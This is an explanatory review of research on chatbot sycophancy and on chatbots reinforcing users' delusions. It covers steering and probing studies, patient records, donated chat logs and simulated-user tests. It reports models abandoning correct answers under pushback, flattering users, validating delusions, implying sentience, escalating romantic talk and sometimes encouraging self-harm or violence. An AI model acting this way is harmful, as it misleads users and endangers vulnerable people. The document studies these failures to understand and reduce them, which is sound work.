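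Praising users and agreeing with their false claims look like different behaviours, but they could have the same cause. A developer could test this by telling the model to stop praising users and counting how often it still agrees with false claims. Prompts tend to change several behaviours at once, though, so researchers have tried steering the model's internal activations instead.

### Difference-in-means

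Most of these studies find directions by subtracting average activations, as in the earlier example of agreeing and correcting replies. The method is known as difference-in-means, and its result depends on which replies the researcher compares. Suppose the two activations have these averages for four kinds of reply:

| | No praise | Praise |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the user | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Agrees with the user | (4, 1) | (4, 3) |

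If each kind is equally common, the agreeing replies average (4, 2) and the correcting ones (1, 2), so the direction for agreement is (3, 0). The same calculation for praise gives (2.5, 3) − (2.5, 1) = (0, 2). Researchers compare two directions a and b by their cosine:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A cosine of 1 means the directions point the same way, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they are opposite. Here the cosine is 0, and adding the agreement direction does not change the second number.

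Now suppose every reply the researcher has either both agrees and praises or does neither. The subtraction gives (4, 3) − (1, 1) = (3, 2), which has a cosine of 0.83 with the agreement direction and 0.55 with the praise direction. Steering with (3, 2) would increase both behaviours, and the researcher might conclude that the model has one sycophancy direction. A vector that steers both behaviours is therefore poor evidence that sycophancy has one cause.

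### Steering agreement and praise separately

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by varying the behaviours independently. They used sums and simple facts, such as which country a city is in, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The user's claim was true in some examples and false in others, and some replies contained added praise.

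In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat after layer 30. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both agreement directions at every layer.

Steering Qwen3-30B along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers. The larger of the side effects on praise and genuine agreement averaged 1.0 point. Steering praise changed its rate by 9.3 points, with a side effect of 0.4 points. The separation was less clean in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering praise changed its rate by 38.8 points and the rate of another behaviour by 7.9.

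These results are good evidence that praise and sycophantic agreement are separable, because each could have risen when the other did but hardly rose. The steering evidence for two separate kinds of agreement is weaker. Before steering, Qwen agreed with all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. Adding a vector that made the model agree more in general would have increased agreement with false claims and left agreement with true claims at its maximum. Subtracting that vector would have reduced agreement with true claims and left agreement with false claims near zero. Vennemeyer and colleagues found this pattern, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model has one general tendency to agree or two separate mechanisms.

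They also ran a harder test with common misconceptions, such as a secret military base under Denver airport. Before steering, Qwen went along with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its replies, so the rate could rise or fall. Steering along the sycophantic direction changed the matching behaviour 4.5 times as much as any other behaviour. For the genuine agreement direction, the ratio was 2.9. Together with the cosines, these results suggest that sycophantic and genuine agreement have partly separate mechanisms. They had no comparable natural test for praise.

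### Testing both sides of a topic

A sycophancy vector is a poor fix if it also stops a chatbot from confirming true statements. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) checked for this by having the simulated user take both sides of every topic, saying in one conversation that the Earth is flat and in another that it is round. Testing both sides also helps distinguish sycophancy from a consistent preference. Llama-3-8B agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films, which looks sycophantic, but it rejected the opposite view about as often. On cats and dogs, however, it agreed with whichever side the user took.

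Buchan then steered the model using the difference between its average activations when disagreeing and when agreeing. Agreement fell by 89% on the topics where the model had endorsed both sides, and by 14% on correct statements of well-established facts. Both rates started above 90%, so different starting rates do not explain the gap.

The activations for justified and unjustified agreement lay in largely different regions, yet the steering vector overlapped almost equally with both. The overlap explains why steering reduced justified agreement as well, but not why it reduced unjustified agreement so much more. Buchan suspects that the difference in effect arises later, as the model generates the reply, or in parts of the model too small for this analysis to detect. Researchers may therefore be able to find a difference in the activations but not use it to steer. However, this analysis covered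 only one model and one simple vector, which was built by comparing agreement with disagreement and not by isolating unjustified agreement.

Changing the prompt worked better than steering. The original prompt asked for a friend's genuine opinion in a casual conversation. With a neutral prompt and no steering, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5%. Combining the neutral prompt with the vector at a lower strength made the model worse, cutting its agreement with correct facts from 100% to 70%.

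### Facts and opinions

Sycophantic agreement may have more than one cause. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared factual and opinion sycophancy in two open models. In each conversation, the user either made a false claim, which the assistant corrected, or stated a strong opinion, on which the assistant stayed neutral. The user then pushed back. For each kind of sycophancy, the researchers trained a probe and made a steering vector, then tested both on the other kind.

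The table gives the probes' area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen sycophantic reply above a randomly chosen non-sycophantic one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two steering vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| Factual probe on factual replies | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual probe on opinion replies | 0.91 | 0.61 |
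| Opinion probe on opinion replies | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion probe on factual replies | 0.87 | 0.70 |

In Gemma, either vector could raise or lower both kinds of sycophancy about equally well. In Llama, opinion sycophancy varied by 59 percentage points with the opinion vector and by 19 with the factual one. Whether the two kinds are one behaviour therefore seems to depend on the model, so a developer can't rely on a result from somebody else's model. Baez and colleagues matched the conversations for length, number of turns and the wording of the pushback, but they acknowledge that other differences between the sets may have affected the vectors.

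Knowing that the directions differed helped a little in reducing sycophancy. In Llama, one combined vector lowered factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14% before too many replies became unusable. With two vectors, the lowest rates were 9% and 7%. Some gain is unsurprising because two adjustable strengths give more settings to choose from.

A developer could also answer the practical question from behaviour alone, by training the model to maintain correct factual answers under pushback and then testing it on opinions. That takes a training run for every idea, whereas comparing two vectors takes a few thousand labelled conversations and access to the weights.

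### The attention heads behind sycophantic agreement

Finding a direction does not tell us which part of the model produced it. Some researchers have looked for the source in attention heads, the components in each layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answered a question correctly, then changed their answer when the user said "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" In Gemma-3-4B, a probe of one layer's overall activations detected the sycophantic cases with 99.6% accuracy, but steering whole layers had unreliable effects. Steering a few attention heads in the middle layers worked better, reducing the share of correct answers that the model abandoned from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama-3.2-3B and from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma. These heads attended particularly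 to the user's expressions of doubt.

In Llama, an instruction to stay truthful worked almost as well as steering the heads. Accuracy after the user's challenge was 37.2% with no intervention, 48.2% with the instruction and 49.3% with steering. Unlike steering, the instruction also improved the model's first answers.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied the process in more detail in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They chose science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user wrote something like "I believe the answer is (B)". They ran the model with and without the opinion, then copied activations from the run without it into the run with it, one layer or head at a time, a method known as activation patching. If copying one part's activations restores the right answer,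 that part helped carry the opinion's influence.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion began to affect the activations at the last token around layer 12, but the model did not start retrieving an answer until layer 17. A control swapped the letters of two answers without stating any opinion, so the model had to change its letter for a legitimate reason. Patching the early layers had almost no effect here, which suggests the early signal was specific to the opinion. A small set of early attention heads carried this signal, and disabling them removed most of the sycophantic agreement while reducing accuracy only slightly. In the other two models, the signal was spread over more heads.

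Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same when the user stated the opinion in a later turn, or described the wrong answer without naming it. Only four were the same when the user just asked "Are you sure?" Several of the heads specific to this vaguer challenge carried information about the model's original correct answer, which suggests that they suppress it. The model seems to use largely different parts to adopt a suggested answer and to abandon its own, even though an audit might count both as giving in. An auditor who knew this would test both kinds of pressure, which would take little extra work.

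### How to check a claimed direction

A direction can appear to predict a behaviour by chance. With 1,536 activations and only 52 replies, some combination of the activations will separate almost any two groups of replies, even groups chosen at random.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) ran into this problem in a pilot of that size, reported in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*. They wanted to predict, just before a model replied to pushback, whether it would abandon a correct answer. Their direction had an AUC of 0.81 on the replies they had used to compute it, but only 0.53 on held-out questions, barely better than guessing.

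They propose four checks. Researchers should hold out whole questions, because replies to the same question are nearly duplicates. They should repeat the analysis with shuffled labels to see what score chance produces. They should test the method on something the activations certainly contain, in this case whether the user had pushed back at all. Finally, they should choose the passing score in advance. With more data, the best scores were 0.58 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.55 in Llama-3.2-1B, well below the required 0.70. The method detected pushback perfectly, so it could find a strong direction where one existed.

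The researchers looked for a single direction at one position in these very small models. A larger model might have such a direction, or the signal might be in the attention heads. Baez and colleagues read the activations after the model had written its reply, when the text already showed whether it had given in. A warning system would need to predict the reply before it exists, which is harder.

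The same study's behavioural results were clearer. Qwen abandoned 50% of its correct answers after a plain "Are you sure?" and 38% after an emotional appeal. Llama abandoned 38% after the plain question and 52% after the emotional appeal. Ranking these pressures by their effect on one model could therefore mislead anyone testing the other.

Steering needs further checks, because a vector can reduce sycophancy without being related to its usual cause. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) used vectors for roles such as Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate, which other researchers had extracted without data on sycophancy, to reduce two models' preference for answers that matched the user's philosophical opinions. On average, these three role vectors had 68% of the effect of a purpose-built sycophancy vector in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. Yet the role vectors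 were nearly perpendicular to the purpose-built one.

In Qwen, random vectors of the same strength also reduced sycophancy on average, and the role vectors' reductions were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations larger. Part of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the model, regardless of direction. A steering claim is more convincing if researchers compare the vector with random ones, as Kelkar and colleagues did, check that the model still agrees when agreement is justified, as Buchan did, and show that the vector works better than a plain instruction.

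*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) used personas to make a model agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. A judge that saw only the replies identified the condition 57.8% of the time, while a probe of the activations identified it every time. However, each condition had its own instructions, and the probe may have detected those. Without personas, the probe was still 96.7% accurate, but the situations now differed between conditions, and it could have relied on those differences. Another check is to remove the corresponding directions from the activations, as in amnesic probing. This changed the model's behaviour by less than 7%, so the directions were probably not what kept the model agreeing.

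### Deference to the user and deference to context

Several kinds of sycophancy could have separate directions and still share a cause earlier in the process. Two studies from October 2026 propose different causes.

Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, think it matters whether the model is talking to somebody. They use the term addressivity for the quality of language that is directed at a person. After its first round of training, a model continues whatever text it receives, and further training teaches it to reply to a user. The researchers used sparse autoencoders and found latents that were more active when the model was answering someone than when it was continuing a text.

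Steering with these latents changed how often chat models abandoned correct answers, how much they validated users in moral conflicts, and how soon they conceded in debates. In the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, 58 of 60 comparisons were significant and in the expected direction, as were 54 of 60 in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. In the versions without chat training, the counts were 0 of 32 and 4 of 32. The researchers also trained two models with the label "John" in place of "user". These models were about as sycophantic towards other names as towards John, so having an addressee seemed to matter more than who it was.

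This is consistent with a shared cause that chat training connects to several kinds of sycophancy, but it does not prove there is one. Making a model more conversational could increase agreement and validation through separate mechanisms.

Models often need to revise an answer when the conversation supplies new information, such as a correction from a reference work. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) propose that factual sycophancy happens when the model gives the user's unsupported word too much weight in such revisions, a cause that does not involve pleasing anyone.

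The behavioural tests used four commercial models, two versions of GPT-5.6 and two of Claude 5. Multiple-choice questions were presented with a claim supporting a wrong answer, and the tests varied who made the claim. The models followed the claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, but they followed it far more often when it came from an expert or a reference work. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. Telling the models that the user would see their answer, rather than only a private grader, made little difference.

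Without any internal evidence, these tests show that a model will adopt a false claim even when the user doesn't hold it. This includes commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot examine. The result about the audience is less decisive, because the researchers told the models in both conditions that only correctness counted, which may have removed any reason to flatter. The tests also cannot show that one mechanism handles every source, because a model that followed users to please them, and experts because experts are usually right, might give much the same answers.

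Shapira and colleagues looked for a shared mechanism in two open models. They estimated which weights contributed most to sycophantic answers and set 1,000 of them, out of billions, to zero. Sycophancy fell and general abilities stayed close to normal, but the models also became less willing to accept correct information from experts, references and tools. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the chosen weights were the same, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the original selection with fresh examples. Sycophancy and accepting reliable information therefore share only part of their mechanism.

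A developer could have learned about the trade-off by testing the models' behaviour. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27%, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Prompts that reduced deference to users also reduced deference to reliable sources. The pruning experiment adds evidence that the two kinds of deference are connected inside a single model, so a repair aimed at one is likely to affect the other unless its designers can separate them. The researchers found no consistent sign that the same weights supported social sycophancy or excessive praise of users' work.

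The two accounts are compatible. A private grader is still an addressee, so switching the audience from user to grader changed only who was addressed, which also made little difference in the experiment with John. Deference to context may explain factual sycophancy but not why a chatbot tells someone they were right to skip a wedding. On present evidence, sycophancy has several causes that share some parts, and the shared parts differ between models.

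### Which kind harms people

Nearly all of this work tests models on quiz questions and scripted opinions, so it shows which behaviours researchers can separate in a model but not which of them harm users. Some trials measured harm more directly and found that people were less willing to make amends after talking to a sycophantic chatbot, but these trials used broader treatments. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that researchers have defined sycophancy as agreeing with false claims, endorsing people's actions, supporting their political views or failing to question how they frame a problem. Their own trials tested active affirmation of the user's views and reasoning. None of these definitions corresponds neatly to a direction researchers have found in a model.

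Conlon and Schwardmann came closer by rating agreement and flattery separately in 30 tasks and comparing each rating with how far the chatbot pushed people's decisions apart. But the tasks differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of either behaviour.

A factorial trial could separate the effects of agreement and praise by steering each independently in one open model. The researchers would first have to confirm that each vector changed only its own behaviour in long personal conversations. Agreement and praise can be separated in arithmetic, but nobody has yet shown this for such conversations. If the trial then found that only agreement caused harm, a developer could remove it and keep the praise.

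## What transcripts and patient records show about chatbots and delusions

Researchers can't ethically run trials to test whether a chatbot makes people delusional, so the evidence comes from patient records, donated chat logs and simulated users. It shows in detail what chatbots say to people with delusions, but gives much less reason to think the chatbots caused the delusions.

### What "AI psychosis" means

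"AI psychosis" is a popular name for psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use. Psychosis can include delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thinking. The reported cases mostly involve delusions alone, and *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that some people have therefore proposed a narrower name, "AI-associated delusions".

Neither name is an established diagnosis, as the literature review *The Parallel Consultation* points out, and researchers define them differently. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) includes any adverse psychological symptoms that follow intense or prolonged use. The Vanderbilt hospital researchers counted only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Rates based on such different definitions can't be compared.

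The label also covers patients with very different histories. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness, who began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis. Within eight weeks he was severely manic and believed he could predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and a full-time job. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot also supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but drugs had brought on his episode.

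People who are becoming manic sleep little, talk a lot and start ambitious projects, so heavy chatbot use may be an early symptom of mania as well as a cause. In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) report a first episode of psychosis in a 26-year-old woman. They say it remains unclear how many such cases are new illness and how many are existing illness getting worse.

### Patients in their first episode

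The Vanderbilt study has since appeared in a journal, with comparisons between groups of patients. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. Of the 28 patients they classed as having AI psychosis, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode. The share was 18% among 17 psychotic patients who had used chatbots harmlessly, such as for recipes, and 29% among 28 who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

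Bergson and colleagues conclude that people in the early phase of psychosis may be especially vulnerable. Age doesn't explain the contrast with the users who weren't harmed, since the median was about 28 in one group and 29 in the other. But doctors probably take a fuller history from someone they are seeing for the first time, and so are more likely to record chatbot use.

A first psychotic episode also may not be a patient's first psychiatric illness. Of the 28 patients, 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before and 25 had taken psychiatric medication. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. In six others, AI had become the subject of the delusion.

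Of the 28 cases, 24 date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That model was known for sycophancy, but the months after its release made up more than half of the search period. Chatbot use was also growing, and doctors had begun to read about AI psychosis in the news.

### The missing denominator

The 28 patients are 0.013% of those who received mental health care. Bergson and colleagues write that this figure converges with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The agreement means little, because the first figure is the share of psychiatric patients whose notes, over more than three years, record that a chatbot made them worse, while the second is the share of users whose messages in one week looked psychotic or manic, whether or not the chatbot contributed.

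Neither figure shows whether chatbots make psychosis more common. Suppose 2 in every 10,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Among 800 million users, that would be 160,000 people a year, and many would be using a chatbot around the time they fell ill. To tell whether chatbots add to that number, researchers would need to know how often psychosis occurs in similar people who don't use chatbots, or who use one that doesn't validate delusions.

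Clinics have not seen an obvious surge in patients with delusions linked to chatbots. *What to make of AI psychosis* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) reports that the psychiatrist John Torous expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but it never came. This could mean that the harm is rare, or that it is more common but patients don't mention it.

Accounts also differ depending on who reports them. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, 60% of accounts from relatives and other observers mentioned a loss of insight, compared with 22% of those from users themselves. All eight reported recoveries came from users. People who still believe their delusions are unlikely to report them as a harm, so a collection of first-hand accounts will overrepresent people who have recovered.

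### What chatbots said in the logs

Chat logs preserve what each side wrote, so researchers don't have to rely on anyone's memory. In the 19 logs that Moore and colleagues analysed, chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and implied that they themselves were sentient in 21.2%. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was more than seven times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and almost four times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

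The chatbots handled crises inconsistently. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages, and the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of them. In about 10%, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. Users also expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages. The paper says in one place that chatbots encouraged these thoughts 17% of the time, and in another place 33%.

After a message that expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that such messages may keep people chatting, but also that they may be more likely when someone is already inclined to chat for a long time.

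The sample lacks a comparison group and leaves out logs with no sign of delusions, and many of the users came from a support group. DelusionEval and the research on mutual influence described next also draw on these logs. Agreement among the three projects is weaker support than it looks because they all depend on the same few people.

### How user and chatbot influence each other

A log also records the order of the messages, so researchers can study who was leading whom. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people's chat logs. A language model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion. A statistical model then predicted each message's label from the labels of earlier messages.

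The model has four paths of influence. A user's delusional message can make the chatbot's next replies more delusional, and a delusional reply can do the same to the user's next messages. Each party can also influence itself. For each path, the model keeps a running total z of recent delusional messages:

z(now) = e^(−λ) × [z(before) + new delusional messages]

The decay rate λ determines how quickly old messages stop mattering. The totals then set the probability p that the chatbot's next reply endorses a delusion:

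log[p / (1 − p)] = α + β₁ × z(user to chatbot) + β₂ × z(chatbot to itself)

The left side is called the log-odds. The constant α is the starting level, and each β is the strength of a path. A matching equation predicts the user's messages. Mehta and colleagues estimated these values for the four paths:

| Path | Strength (β) | Turns until half the influence is gone | Average push towards delusion (log-odds) |
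|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The user's influence on the chatbot is by far the strongest at first, but it fades within a turn or two. The chatbot's influence on itself is weaker and lasts much longer, so it accumulates. This self-influence had the largest average effect of the four types of influence.

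When nothing delusional has come before, the chatbot has a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion, based on the average estimate of α, −2.57. If the man with the headlines sends one message about the code, z for the first path becomes e^(−1.51), or 0.22. Multiplied by 5.68, this adds 1.25 to the log-odds and raises the chance to 21%. If the chatbot resists and he changes the subject, the chance falls to 9% for the following reply.

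Suppose the chatbot has been confirming the code for a long time. Its running total levels off at about 3.2, which adds 4.0 to the log-odds. The chance that the next reply endorses the delusion is then 81%, even if the man's recent messages have been ordinary. A long run of delusional messages from him, with no delusional replies, would bring the chance to only 28%.

The model therefore suggests a different fix from making the chatbot less agreeable. Halving the strength of the path from user to chatbot would lower the 28% to 15%, making the chatbot less likely to start confirming the code, but it would leave the 81% unchanged. Halving the chatbot's influence on itself would lower the 81% to 37%. In practice, the developer would need a chatbot that can take back what it said an hour ago and tell the man that the headlines never contained a code. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether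 chatbots can recover after a harmful reply, as well as whether they avoid giving one.

### How far the mutual-influence model can be trusted

The evidence that chatbots influence users is that the model fit much worse without the path from chatbot to user, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 for three parameters. The chatbot's earlier messages helped predict the user's next one, even after the model accounted for the user's own history. Statisticians call this Granger causality, but it does not establish causation.

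A lasting topic could produce the same pattern. If a conversation stays on coded headlines for 50 messages, delusional messages from both sides will cluster together, and the clustering may appear as influence in the model's results. The user's earlier messages also remain in the chatbot's context, so a long run of delusional replies may be a response to them and not to the chatbot's own words. Labelling errors could add to the effect. The labelling model received the three preceding messages along with each new one, and about a quarter of the chatbot messages it marked as delusional were not delusional according to human raters.

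Researchers could use stored conversations, without involving any patients, to test whether a chatbot's earlier replies influence its later ones. They would replace the chatbot's delusional replies with neutral ones, keep the user's messages the same, and see whether the chatbot's next reply changed.

DelusionEval comes close to testing whether a model can recover after endorsing a delusion, because the newer models had to continue conversations in which an older chatbot had often already done so. GPT-5.4 mostly avoided endorsing the delusions, so a model can depart from earlier replies, at least when another model wrote them. Longer histories made this harder. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after suicidal messages rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. An extra 100 messages also raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points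 after they adjusted for how often the behaviour had already appeared, which suggests that length itself matters.

The original chatbots showed delusional behaviour in 86.2% of their replies, far more than GPT-4o did in the replay, even though GPT-4o had written most of the original replies. Selecting conversations that went badly would produce some of this gap, and the original product's memory or system prompt may account for the rest.

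### Simulated users

Researchers can use simulations to test different chatbots with the same user, which they can't do with real logs. Au Yeung and colleagues wrote 16 conversations of 12 turns in which a user develops a romantic, messianic or similar delusion and then proposes to act on it. They ran these with eight models and scored each reply from 0, for challenging the delusion, to 2, for amplifying it. The average was 0.91. The models suggested seeking help in only 37% of the turns where it was appropriate, and they did worse when the user hinted at the delusion and the planned harm than when the user stated them openly.

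In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who begins with worries about online tracking and becomes psychotic over 30 messages, one for each day. Four raters judged when each of 15 models began to treat the messages as a possible sign of a mental health problem. The researchers describe four harmful trajectories.

| Trajectory | Models | What happened |
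|---|---|---|
| Premature medicalisation | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Clinical view on day 3, with advice to stop using the chatbot |
| Recognition without safeguarding | GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | Stable clinical view by days 21 and 24, but never advised stepping away |
| Delayed and unstable recognition | GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro, four older Claude models | No clinical view until days 21 to 26 |
| Co-construction of the delusion | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4 | No clinical view in 30 days |

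Claude Sonnet 4 is in the worst group here, but it had the best scores of the eight models in the Psychogenic Machine test. The difference is probably due to the scripts. The Psychogenic Machine scripts move quickly to dangerous requests, while the script here builds up through questions that each seem reasonable, so a model can pass that test and fail this one. Some of the ranking may also be chance, because each model had only one conversation.

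Flagging signs of psychosis early isn't always good. On day 3, the simulated user has slept badly and asks whether corporations can track people closely enough to influence their habits, which many healthy people also wonder about. A matching script for a user who is merely worried would show which models can distinguish psychosis from ordinary worry.

Both of these scripts were fixed, so the user's messages never responded to the chatbot's replies. Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, had a language model play the user by imitating real people's Reddit posts. Over 34 turns, delusion-related language increased when the posts came from people who wrote often about psychosis-like experiences, and stayed level or fell when they came from similar people who did not. Giving the chatbot a running score of the user's language made the increase much smaller. However, a language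 model wrote both sides, so the increase may reflect how models imitate troubled people more than how troubled people respond to chatbots. The Reddit forums also covered daydreaming and feelings of unreality, which are not delusions.

### Whether the model noticed

A chatbot that confirms a delusion may have failed to recognise it, or may have recognised it and confirmed it anyway. The first problem calls for better detection, while the second calls for changing how the model responds to delusions it recognises.

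*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) used 4,200 simulated conversations to compare how chatbots respond to distressed users with and without delusions. Each simulated user had two equally distressed versions, only one of which was deluded. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their turns. Several open models did far worse. During the most dangerous phase of the conversation, OLMo-3-7B urged the user to get help at least once in 66% of conversations without a delusion, but in only 22% of those with one. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 37% and 11%.

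The models could detect the distress. When the researchers told them to assess it before replying, every model gave the highest rating to at least 88% of the late messages, with or without a delusion. But OLMo missed 80% of the delusional messages when asked to look for them, so poor detection may explain much of its failure. Qwen was much better at detecting them but still rarely intervened, which looks more like going along with the delusion. Two models that behave similarly may therefore need different fixes.

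The models confirmed delusions less often when asked to assess the delusion and then write themselves guidance on how to reply. Asking them to assess distress did not have this effect. A summary of the conversation seemed to make the problem worse, perhaps because it repeated the delusion just before the model replied.

In the simulations, models were also less likely to intervene after accepting a deluded user's premises for many turns in a row. When the user had no delusion, accepting premises was associated with slightly more intervention. Comforting the user was associated with less intervention in both cases, so it doesn't explain the difference. A chatbot might therefore be able to sympathise with the man's fear without accepting that the headlines contain a code, as clinicians are trained to do.

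A third possible explanation, besides missing the delusion and going along with it, is that the model recognises the claims as unreal but wrongly assumes that the user does too. In DelusionEval, the written reasoning of one Qwen model frequently justified its replies as role play or creative writing. In one case, it reasoned that it should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense" but was alive within the narrative. However, written reasoning may leave out what determined the reply.

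Asking a model for an assessment has a similar weakness, because the request changes the model's input. The answer shows what the model can recognise when prompted, but the model may not have computed this during an ordinary chat. Sterna and colleagues concede that their results can't distinguish a real representation of the user's condition from a set of surface cues. Researchers would have to read a model's activations during an ordinary reply to find out what it computes unprompted.

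## Internal causes of validating a user's false beliefs

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) looked inside an OpenAI model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. The latent they found had little obvious connection with agreeing. Other researchers think models reinforce delusions when they drift from their usual role as an assistant. A third possibility, based on the chat logs, is that a chatbot tends to stay consistent with what it has already written.

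### Scoring latents on pairs of replies

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to an appropriate reply on one run and an undesirable one on another. Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 148 pairs of such replies. The topic and length of the conversation can't explain why one reply in a pair was worse, because both replies followed the same prompt.

For the same reason, the activations on the prompt are identical for both replies, so subtracting one set from the other would give zero. The researchers instead used attribution, an estimate of how much each latent's activity on the prompt raised the probability of each reply.

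Let x be how far the prompt's activations point along a latent's direction, and x̄ the average of x over a large collection of prompts. Let L be the loss for a given reply, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. If the researchers set the latent to its average and leave everything else alone, the loss changes by:

ΔL = L(x̄) − L(x)

A positive ΔL means that the reply becomes less probable, so the latent had been helping to produce it. Calculating this exactly takes a separate run of the model for every latent, and the team's autoencoders typically have two million. A first-order approximation avoids this by treating the loss as a straight line near x. With g for the slope of the loss at x:

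L(x̄) ≈ L(x) + g(x̄ − x)

ΔL ≈ −g(x − x̄)

One calculation gives the slopes for all latents. The researchers averaged each latent's score over the prompt, subtracted the score for the good reply from the score for the bad one, and averaged the differences over all pairs.

Suppose the man with the headlines sends a message that activates two latents, one for dramatic language and one for television.

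| | Dramatic language | Television |
|---|---|---|
| Value on this prompt, x | 3 | 6 |
| Average value, x̄ | 1 | 1 |
| Slope for a reply that confirms the code | −0.4 | −0.02 |
| Score for that reply | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Slope for a reply that questions the code | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| Score for that reply | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Difference between the scores | 1.0 | 0 |

The television latent is more active, but it doesn't shift the odds between the two replies. Setting the dramatic-language latent to its average would reduce the odds of confirming the code rather than questioning it by a factor of about 2.7 (e^1.0).

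The approximation fails when the slope changes a lot between x and x̄. Suppose the probability of the confirming reply is σ(x), where σ is the S-shaped function used to train the steering vector, with x = 6 and x̄ = 0. The reply is then 99.75% probable and the slope is only −0.0025, so the score is 0.015. Setting the latent to its average would cut the probability to 50% and raise the loss by 0.69, about 46 times the estimate. A latent that largely determines the reply can therefore get a score near zero. Averaging the slope over several points between x and x̄ would reduce the error, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing used the simple version. They then tested the highest-scoring latents by steering, which can reveal latents that scored too high but misses any that scored too low to be selected.

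### The "provocative" latent

The researchers steered with each of the 100 latents with the largest differences in score, subtracting it from the model that validated beliefs and adding it to a separate model that behaved well. For comparison, they also tested the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the two models. More latents in the first set changed the rate of undesirable validation, and the first set had a larger average effect.

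They repeated the analysis, this time with 35 pairs of replies, on a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and that had also become malicious on unrelated subjects. The same latent ranked first in both analyses. Adding it to a well-behaved model raised undesirable validation by 40% and broad misalignment by 53%, more than any other latent they tested.

The researchers named this latent the "provocative" feature. The words it promotes most include "outrage", "screaming" and "unleash", and it is most active on heated political commentary. GPT-5 described the replies the latent produced as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary".

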